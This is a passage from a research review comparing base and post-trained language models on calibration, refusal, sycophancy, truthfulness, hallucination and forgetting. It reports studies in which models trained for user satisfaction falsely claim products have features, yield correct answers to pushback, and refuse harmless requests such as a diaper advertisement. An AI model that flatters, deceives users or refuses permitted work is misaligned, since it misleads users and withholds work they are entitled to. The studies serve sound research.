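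The Gemma result is consistent with the theory. The pretraining loss favors accurate probabilities on the text a model trains on, and a few hundred thousand assistant conversations are not much like exam questions. The damage to calibration can also spread far from the training data. In Yoruba, which the fine-tuning data did not include, confidence rose but accuracy did not change. A penalty applied only on the training prompts would not have directly covered the Yoruba questions.

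Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of training from that of the *chat template*, the fixed format that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. They compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their averages work out as follows:

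| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

They report that the first step raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, which tripled the calibration error. The increase in ECE ranged from 0.023 for Llama 3.1 70B (0.057 to 0.080) to 0.322 for Gemma 3 4B (0.062 to 0.384). These ECE figures count the probability of all four options, including those the model rejects, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE computed only on chosen answers.

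The chat template adds only a little here, but it matters more when someone asks the model to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked models how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 when the models gave a percentage, and 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". Moving the answer into the user's turn lowered ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26 on average, depending on the method, so a developer can reduce some of the overconfidence by changing the prompt, without changing the weights.

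Honesty norms and calibration overlap, so corrupting one might harm the other. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.1) to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting, and earned 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, its ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103 (p = 0.38), which was 0.005 higher than the ECE of a control model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers (p = 0.41). Chance alone would produce differences this large about two times in five.

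The result is close to null, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.05 wide, so the test could have missed a moderate effect, though probably not one as large as the average effect of instruction tuning. Sahoo did not train a version without the KL penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty protected calibration. The starting point, Qwen3-8B, is also the post-trained release, although the paper calls it a base model. Before the sycophancy training, it corrected the planted error in two of three sample conversations, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance kept the effect small. The study therefore gives a little evidence that short training on one bad habit leaves an assistant's calibration roughly intact elsewhere, but no evidence about drift from a pretrained model.

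### Where the base model is a poor standard

If post-training makes a well-calibrated base model less calibrated, then holding calibration to the base model works for a model that answers immediately. But many current models reason at length before answering, and base models are poorly calibrated when they reason first.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration error of Qwen3-8B on competition-level mathematics, using a smoothed form of ECE that is read the same way as the standard one. The base version had an error of 0.017 when it gave a short answer at once and 0.203 when it reasoned first. The post-trained version had an error of 0.126 when it reasoned first, so matching the base model in that case would have made its calibration worse. When the post-trained version had to answer in one sentence, however, its error was 0.507.

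The theory explains the base model's failure. Before it has worked through a hard problem, the model cannot predict which answer it will reach, so it lacks the information to correct its confidence from the first token. As a result, it is usually underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its lead was often small. If 30 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers, the sampled confidence is only 60%. Rewarding correct answers makes the most common answer more frequent, which at first improves calibration. A tight penalty would keep the model underconfident. On the harder problems, however, post-trained models that reasoned were overconfident, so training can also make a model too confident.

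Stated confidence is a different problem. A base model learns how people use phrases like "I'm 90% sure", but nothing in pretraining directly ties that number to how often the model itself is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six base models for percentages and found expected calibration errors between 0.17 and 0.52, averaging 0.39. The post-trained models with the chat template were worse, at 0.61. The base models did better on this measure but were still poorly calibrated, so a KL penalty on the words that express confidence would help preserve that poor calibration.

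A developer also can't rely on token probabilities to measure confidence after a model has reasoned. The model has usually settled on its final answer during the reasoning, so the answer's tokens have a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. On questions that require combining several facts, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports an ECE of 0.36 for the token probabilities of a model trained by ordinary RLVR, almost the same as the 0.37 for its stated confidence.

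### Repairing calibration without the base model

A simple way to reduce overconfidence is to change the targets in supervised fine-tuning. Normally the actual next token has a target probability of 100%. *Label smoothing* with a rate of 0.1 lowers this to roughly 90% and spreads the remainder evenly over the vocabulary. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) shows that this amounts to adding a forward KL penalty whose reference is a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. This reference contains no information about language or facts, but the penalty grows steeply as the model's probabilities for alternative tokens approach zero, so it directly counteracts overconfidence.

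In models fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 data, label smoothing lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral-7B, from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy changed by half a point or less. In the multilingual tests by Huang and colleagues, smoothing lowered ECE from 0.317 to 0.044 for the Gemma model whose calibration had worsened, making it slightly better calibrated than its base version.

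Smoothing helps less with small models that have large vocabularies, such as Llama 3.2 1B. Their narrow final layers limit how much probability they can put on one token, so they have less overconfidence to remove, and smoothing cannot correct underconfidence. Smoothing also needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. Custom code by Huang and colleagues cut the memory for computing the loss and its gradients on 8,192 tokens from 28,000 to 1,164 megabytes. Their experiments stop at SFT, so they don't show whether the benefit survives later reinforcement learning.

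Another repair corrects the model's output without changing the model. Sahoo used 200 questions with known answers to fit a small adjustment to the probabilities of the four options. On 800 other questions, this lowered the ECE of the sycophantic model from 0.107 to 0.042 and that of the original from 0.101 to 0.060. The drop for the sycophantic model was roughly ten times the rise caused by sycophancy training, but the adjustment works only where there is a fixed list of options.

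Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration itself. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and changed the usual right-or-wrong reward to

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p². For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 99% earns 0.41. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

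The Brier score works partly because it has an upper limit, which a logarithmic score lacks. With a logarithmic score, an answer given at 50% confidence and right half of the time would earn −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The model could therefore earn more by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and used no KL penalty. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason for doubt. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

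| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Under ordinary RLVR, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because the model's answers were correct more often. Its accuracy of 0.63 and ECE of 0.37 add up to 1, as one would expect if it reported near-100% confidence every time. On the other datasets, where its accuracy hardly changed, its ECE rose.

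A low ECE can be misleading too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can get an ECE close to zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, which doesn't help a user judge any particular answer. But the model with the calibration reward was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, under ordinary RLVR.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extended the method by having models state separate confidences in their reasoning and their answer. When the answer is right, the reward falls if the two figures differ, and when it is wrong, the reward falls further the more confident the model was in its reasoning. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and compared the new reward with ordinary RLVR and with Damani and colleagues' reward. The other subjects in the table combine general reasoning and factual questions.

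| Starting model | Questions | ECE before training | Ordinary RLVR | Damani and colleagues | Lee and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| | Other subjects | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| | Other subjects | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's outputs | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
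| | Other subjects | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Both calibration rewards produced better calibration than the starting model in every row, but they can lower accuracy. With the Llama model, ordinary RLVR reached 59.5% on mathematics, the reward from Damani and colleagues 52.1%, and the new one 56.7%. On other subjects, all three kinds of training lowered that model's accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 percentage points. An ECE of 0.16 to 0.19 on unfamiliar subjects is still far from good calibration.

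These rewards depend on an answer key. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) tried to train without one by treating a model's more confident answers as the preferred ones. With PPO, the ECE of Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.161 to 0.051 on an elementary science test but barely changed on two sets of arithmetic problems. DPO raised it on all three datasets. Ordinary RLHF with a leading reward model raised ECE on both arithmetic sets, in one case from 0.122 to 0.178. So when nobody knows the right answers, developers have no dependable replacement for the base model's probabilities.

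The calibration reward can also leave sampled confidence badly wrong. Ideally, the model always gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. If asked 50 times about a date it should be 70% sure of, such a model would name the same year every time, with a stated confidence of 70%. That stated confidence would be correct, but its sampled confidence would be 100%, which is 30 percentage points too high. A developer who detects doubtful answers by asking a question several times would therefore still have a reason to keep the model's answers close to the base model's. That reason is weaker for an ordinary assistant because users see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out.

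## Refusal, honesty and factual knowledge before and after post-training

The base model is a worse standard for refusal than for calibration, and it is a better standard for some norms of honesty than for others. Post-training has also made some kinds of dishonesty more common, so a behavior left free to drift will not necessarily improve.

### How often base models refuse

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful requests to three versions of Llama 3.1 8B and counted the replies that opened with phrases such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The base model refused 21% of the time, an SFT version 99%, and Meta's own assistant 98%. None of them refused more than 1% of harmless requests. If each model's refusal rate were its probability of refusing every harmful request, going from 21% to 99% would involve a drift of about 1.5 nats, and the reward for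 refusing would have to exceed the reward for helping by 5.9β. At a β of 5, which kept confidence in a date close to the reference in the earlier example, that difference is nearly 30.

Other base models refuse more often. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a LessWrong post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on a different set of 100 harmful requests. On average, the base versions refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions 90%. Readers objected that these might not be pure base models. The pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included synthetic text and instruction examples, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. But LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. Many of its replies were what the post calls "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't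 understand or can't help.

How often a base model refuses depends on the prompt as well as the training data. According to a comment under the post, Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labeled the speakers only as "User" and "Assistant", but refused all of them when the prompt introduced the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. Another reader remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". The penalized optimum depends on the reference model's probability of refusing, so a developer can shift that optimum by changing the reference model's prompt.

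Developers can also change the base model itself. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular reflections on safety during pretraining cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a variant. But models built for safety can also refuse harmless requests. SafeLM, another such model, declined to write a diaper advertisement because it involved children's products.

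A post-trained checkpoint is a better standard for refusal, but it also has flaws. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful requests into up to 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave unsafe help with none of the English requests but with 13.7% of the translations. GPT-OSS-20B helped with only 0.4% of the translations but refused 31.8% of similarly worded harmless requests. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

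Further training can also make a model refuse less often. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that saw either ordinary web text or safety-related text at the end of pretraining and then went through the same later stages. DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, lowered refusal of harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points in the models that saw web text and 6.8 in those that saw safety-related text. Refusals fell by under 2 points on AdvBench, the set of requests that Du and colleagues used, but by 12 to 16 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts. DPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model did not prevent the drop.

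### Common falsehoods

TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, shows why the base model can be a poor standard for truthfulness. Pretraining text repeats popular errors, and a model that predicts such text well will repeat them too. Whether moving away from the base model helps depends on the training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), RLHF raised TruthfulQA scores significantly. The paper suggests that one reason is that the instructions told the people comparing answers that "lying isn't helpful". *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found the opposite with other models and data. Accuracy on the test's 817 questions fell by 25% on average, and SFT contributed most of the decline.

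*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions in five model families. Post-training changed accuracy by only a few points on general knowledge and science questions, but by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. Ordinary factual knowledge in these families stayed fairly close to the base model even without a special effort to keep it there.

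### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each training stage of three models with published recipes. One test starts with mathematical and medical questions that the model answers correctly, then has the user argue for a wrong answer. Another describes a user's background and opinions and asks which side of a debate the model takes, so a model that ignored the user would agree about half of the time. The last uses requests for personal advice and counts replies that validate users, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. The figures are percentages of sycophantic responses:

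| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
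| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The base models yielded to rebuttals most often but were the least sycophantic about opinions and personal advice. A single penalty for departing from the base model's "honesty" would therefore keep the model close to bad behavior on rebuttals as well as better behavior on opinions and advice. The choice of checkpoint also matters, since SmolLM3 yielded to only 24.5% of rebuttals after *mid-training*, a late round of pretraining on selected data, but SFT brought the rate back up to 53.4%.

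In these models, preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, although researchers usually blame it for sycophancy because people like answers that agree with them. The largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came during RLVR, which followed preference training. But human preferences may have played a part, since other models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data.

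An answer-change rate can also mislead. Yao and colleagues measured how far a model's correct answer leads a wrong one in log-probability, and how much a user's statement such as "I think the answer is B" reduces that lead. For example, if the correct answer leads by 1 nat in a base model and the statement reduces the lead by 1.5, the model switches to the wrong answer. If post-training raises the lead to 6 nats and the statement's effect to 3, the model keeps the correct answer, even though the statement's effect has doubled.

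Something similar happened in the real models, where post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty. The post-trained models therefore flipped less often, but the claim moved them at least as much. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons, repeated for each model family and each of four datasets, base and post-trained models agreed on which source deserved more weight in 196 of 200 cases.

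This makes it harder to keep calibration close to the base model's while leaving honesty free to change. The larger leads accompany the overconfidence found in calibration tests. A penalty that kept the leads as small as the base model's would help calibration, but a false claim in the prompt would then change more answers, unless training also taught the model to give such claims less weight.

The result was different in conversation, when the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Three base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base did. On the 20% of questions where they were least certain, the released models gave up more than half of their correct answers.

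Base models yielded much more often in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which used different objections, with rebuttals that grew from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. When Yao and colleagues had the user name another answer, the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it about half of the time, close to the 59% for the same model in the table, where it is the starting point of Tülu 3. A bare objection may have so little effect on a base model because it contains no answer to copy.

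Ideally, a model would yield to the user less when it has better reason to be certain. Post-trained versions of OLMo 2 switched to the user's answer on every question where they were most certain. Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter of such questions, fewer than its base model, so post-training can improve this behavior.

A one-sided limit is an alternative to a tight or loose penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward answers. It then derives the policy that is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum while being no more sycophantic than the base model. In the figures above, this limit would have stopped Tülu 3's agreement with opinions rising from 72% to 93.5%, without interfering with the model's improvement on rebuttals.

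### Honesty can fail while knowledge survives

Some preference training does much more damage. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a simulated shop where an assistant advises customers who want a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information says that the product has the feature, says that it lacks it, or leaves the matter open. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction:

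| What the assistant knows | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers estimated what the model "believed" by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and reading the probability of each option. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims did. In their view, the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. A developer who checked only for changes in factual knowledge might have seen little wrong.

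The training rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could find out whether the advice was true, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical recipe. The "before" model is the one that entered this round of RLHF, which may not be a raw pretrained model. The result still shows that a loose penalty can allow pleasing falsehoods when the reward favors them.

### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

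If a model has never seen a person's birthday, a calibrated guess gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Any date the model writes will almost certainly be wrong, and the reader will see the date without any sign of that uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize this into an argument about base models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Half of the statements in their imagined test are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random errors. The language model serves as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. They prove that

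err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability that the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the probability that the training distribution gives them.

The proof covers both ways of failing the test. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must put about as much probability on rejected statements as real text does. There are few valid statements, and each rejected one has little probability, so most of the model's probability on rejected statements falls on errors. For birthdays missing from the training data, the judge can do no better than chance,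 so its error rate, err_iiv, is about one half. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the lower bound on the model's error rate is close to 100%.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that appear exactly once approximates the probability that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from a pattern. The theorem also assumes error-free training text, and mistakes in real text add further errors.

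After pretraining, δ should be small, because if it were large, rescaling the probability of all accepted statements would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues gave much the same reason for calibrated answers.

A model can avoid these errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise writing "I don't know". By the theorem, such a model must have a large δ, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its output than in its training text. But its answers need not be overconfident, since they could all be right. Keeping a model's confidence accurate is therefore a different goal from keeping the base model's probabilities for whole texts, and the latter preserves false statements.

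"Valid" also has a narrow meaning in this line of work. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is whatever the distribution of documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia leaves out.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual scoring discourages it. If a correct answer earns 1 and both errors and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 0.3% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Training a model to score well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

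Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t). For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, an error costs 1 point, and an answer that is right 70% of the time earns 0.4 on average. With t at 0.9, an error costs 9, and the same answer loses 2 points on average, so the model should abstain. Stating the threshold lets one model follow the best policy for every level of caution. It also makes good abstention depend on calibration: a model that is 99% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time will answer when it should not.

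A tight penalty on drift from the base model can stop a model from learning to say "I don't know" to factual questions. Suppose the base model says it to 1% of questions about obscure birthdays, and the developer wants 99%. The drift, measured as KL divergence, is 4.5 nats even if the model's relative probabilities for the dates stay exactly the same. If there is only one way to abstain, the chain rule for KL divergence splits the total drift into two parts that add together. The first is the drift in whether the model answers at all, and the second is the drift among its answers multiplied by the probability of answering. A developer could penalize only the second part, but would need a way to tell answers from abstentions during training.

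Ordinary SFT often increases hallucination. *TruthRL* (2025) found that training on correct answers raised both accuracy and hallucination, especially when the model had no documents to consult. This is probably because training on facts the model does not know teaches it to answer even when it lacks the knowledge. SFT methods that account for what the model knows reduced hallucination with little loss of accuracy. TruthRL's reinforcement learning method lowered hallucination by 24.1% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions with retrieved documents, and it also made the model better at abstaining when appropriate.

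A model with a high refusal rate may still give answers alongside its refusals. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images, including images that lack the needed evidence. In one test condition, SFT and ORPO, a form of preference training, raised refusal to between 84% and 95%. DPO reached 89% with one model but only 31% and 40% with two others. Up to a third of the responses combined a refusal with an answer. A reward that checks only for refusal wording would not detect these mixed responses.

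### What changes inside the model

Researchers cannot tell from behavior alone whether post-training has erased something from a model or only changed how the model uses it. Du and colleagues therefore looked for internal representations of knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence in base and post-trained models, mainly from the Llama and Mistral families.

To study knowledge, the researchers used pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement, saved its internal activations, and copied them one at a time into a run on the false statement. If a copy pushed the verdict from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", that layer and word position carried relevant knowledge. The resulting maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its assistant version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, though the maps leave out weaker effects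 and could miss small changes. Activations from the base model almost always worked when copied into the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

To find a direction for *truthfulness* in a model's activations, the researchers subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. A classifier built from the base model's direction recognized true statements in the assistant's activations about as well as one built from the assistant's own direction, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to the assistant's activations also changed whether it labeled statements true or false about as effectively. This fits the shop experiment, in which the model still distinguished truth from falsehood but stopped reporting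 it. Both results concern simple claims, so they are weak evidence about whether a model's knowledge of obscure facts survives.

The refusal direction, calculated from harmful and harmless requests, changed much more. Adding its own direction made the Llama assistant refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction transfers poorly, although it did make the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests.

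*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reached the more conservative conclusion that base models' activations already lined up with the corresponding chat models' refusal direction on harmful requests, but not on harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues also found that the chat direction worked in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, though less well in LLaMA 1. The findings are compatible if base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones and post-training mostly changes how they respond. In that case, a developer might want to preserve the recognition of harm while leaving the response free to change.

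To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which change how spread out a model's probabilities are but have little effect on which token ranks first. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. Protecting them during training would probably not preserve calibration.

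### Which tokens change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 32B before and after RLVR. At each position in the trained models' solutions to competition mathematics problems, it compared the trained and base models' next-token probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that cannot exceed 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, even though DAPO has no KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model. For a model trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe, it was close to zero at more than 98% of positions.

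These few changes had a large effect on accuracy. The researchers let the base model write solutions but substituted the SimpleRL model's choice of token at some of the positions where the two differed most. Fewer than 40 substitutions per solution, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from about 8% to the SimpleRL model's 25%. Conversely, putting fewer than 30 of the base model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's solutions lowered accuracy to about 8%. Average drift can therefore be low even when a few token choices account for nearly all of the useful change, and a penalty strong enough to block those choices would remove most of the benefit.

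The changes were most common near the start of a solution, where the model chooses an approach, and became slightly more common again near the end. They often involved common function words and words connected with reasoning, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. Whether a prediction changed depended on more than the word itself, since "the" was among the most frequent tokens at changed positions but was unaffected in most places it appeared. DAPO also changed some predictions that the base model had made with confidence, so a rule that protected every confident token would have blocked part of what the model learned.

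SFT's changes were much more widespread. A longer version of *Sparse but Critical* (2026) adds that they extended over the whole response, and that SFT made next-token predictions much more certain than the base model's. The tests of both kinds of training used mathematical and scientific problems, so the pattern may not hold for refusals or conversation.

The substitutions show which changes produced the gain in accuracy. Most comparisons of released models cannot show this, because the developers changed the data, the rewards and the training method together. The size of a change also does not show whether it was needed. Refusal of harmful requests and agreement with users' opinions both rose sharply after pretraining, but developers intended only the first. A prediction that stayed the same may be a fact worth keeping or a misconception that nobody corrected.

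## Experiments on forgetting: does drift predict what is lost?

*Forgetting* is the loss of an ability that a model had before a round of training. Unlike comparisons of released models, experiments on forgetting start from one model and train it in several ways. They test whether drift on one kind of prompt also damages unrelated abilities, which would be a weakness of the proposal. If it does, a developer who loosens the penalty for drift on harmful requests to improve refusals may also make the model forget some facts, even without loosening the penalty on factual questions.

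### One curve for many training runs

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small assistant, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on one new task at a time: mathematics problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. Stronger models wrote the example answers for two of the SFT tasks. For mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 tried each problem up to 16 times, and the researchers kept one solution with the right final answer.

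A model trained with cautious settings forgets little but also learns little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. They measured forgetting on six older benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), IFEval (precise instructions, such as a word limit) and HumanEval (programming). Models trained with RL learned the new task while their scores on these benchmarks hardly changed, whereas with SFT those scores fell as performance on the new task improved. The drop was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where the benchmark scores fell sharply for even a small gain.

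The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the forward KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. This is surprising because those prompts are unrelated to the older benchmarks.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a much smaller experiment, which the researchers could repeat hundreds of times. A three-layer network learned to sort pictures of clothing and to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It answered the second question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and tested how well it still recognized clothing. A quadratic curve relating forgetting to drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting between runs (R² = 0.96).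 For the language models, the corresponding figure was 71%, a weaker but still strong relation.

In the image task, reverse KL, the version used in the usual penalty, predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58, even when they gave more importance to weights that mattered for the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does.

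The image task also allowed something close to a causal test. Suppose the network, shown a 4, gives 18% to each of the five even digits and 2% to each odd one. It can become perfectly accurate by dropping the odd digits and giving 20% to each even one, a reverse KL of 0.11 nats. In one version of the SFT data, the label for every even digit was "0". Learning that rule also gives perfect accuracy, but it moves the network 1.71 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest perfectly accurate distribution for each picture, the *oracle*, and used it for the SFT labels. The network then forgot less than it did under RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. In this task, at least, SFT's extra forgetting came from the answers it taught.

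### Why a model's own answers limit drift

RL trains on the model's own latest answers (it is *on-policy*), whereas SFT can teach phrasings that the model would rarely choose. If the reward is 1 or 0, discarding the wrong samples and rescaling the probabilities of the right ones gives the distribution closest to the current model that always earns the reward. Each RL update moves the model a little toward that distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process ends at the policy nearest to the starting model that always earns the reward, as long as the policies the network can represent form a suitably convex family. Real neural networks don't meet that condition, so the theorem helps explain why RL tends to stay close to the starting model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

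Even when β is zero, RL implicitly limits drift because training on the model's own answers tends to find a top-scoring policy close to the starting model.

RL also differs from SFT in learning from wrong answers, so the researchers tested the effect of this separately from the effect of on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers. On the chemistry task, they compared two on-policy methods, GRPO and a simpler RL method that uses only correct answers, with SFT and SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with much less drift, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

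This restraint does not protect calibration on the questions used for training. If the model gives the right date 70% of the time, the nearest policy that always gives it is only 0.36 nats away. On-policy training preserves the model's preferences among answers that earn the same reward, such as two correct phrasings, but nothing in it preserves uncertainty that lowers the reward.

### A looser relation in other models

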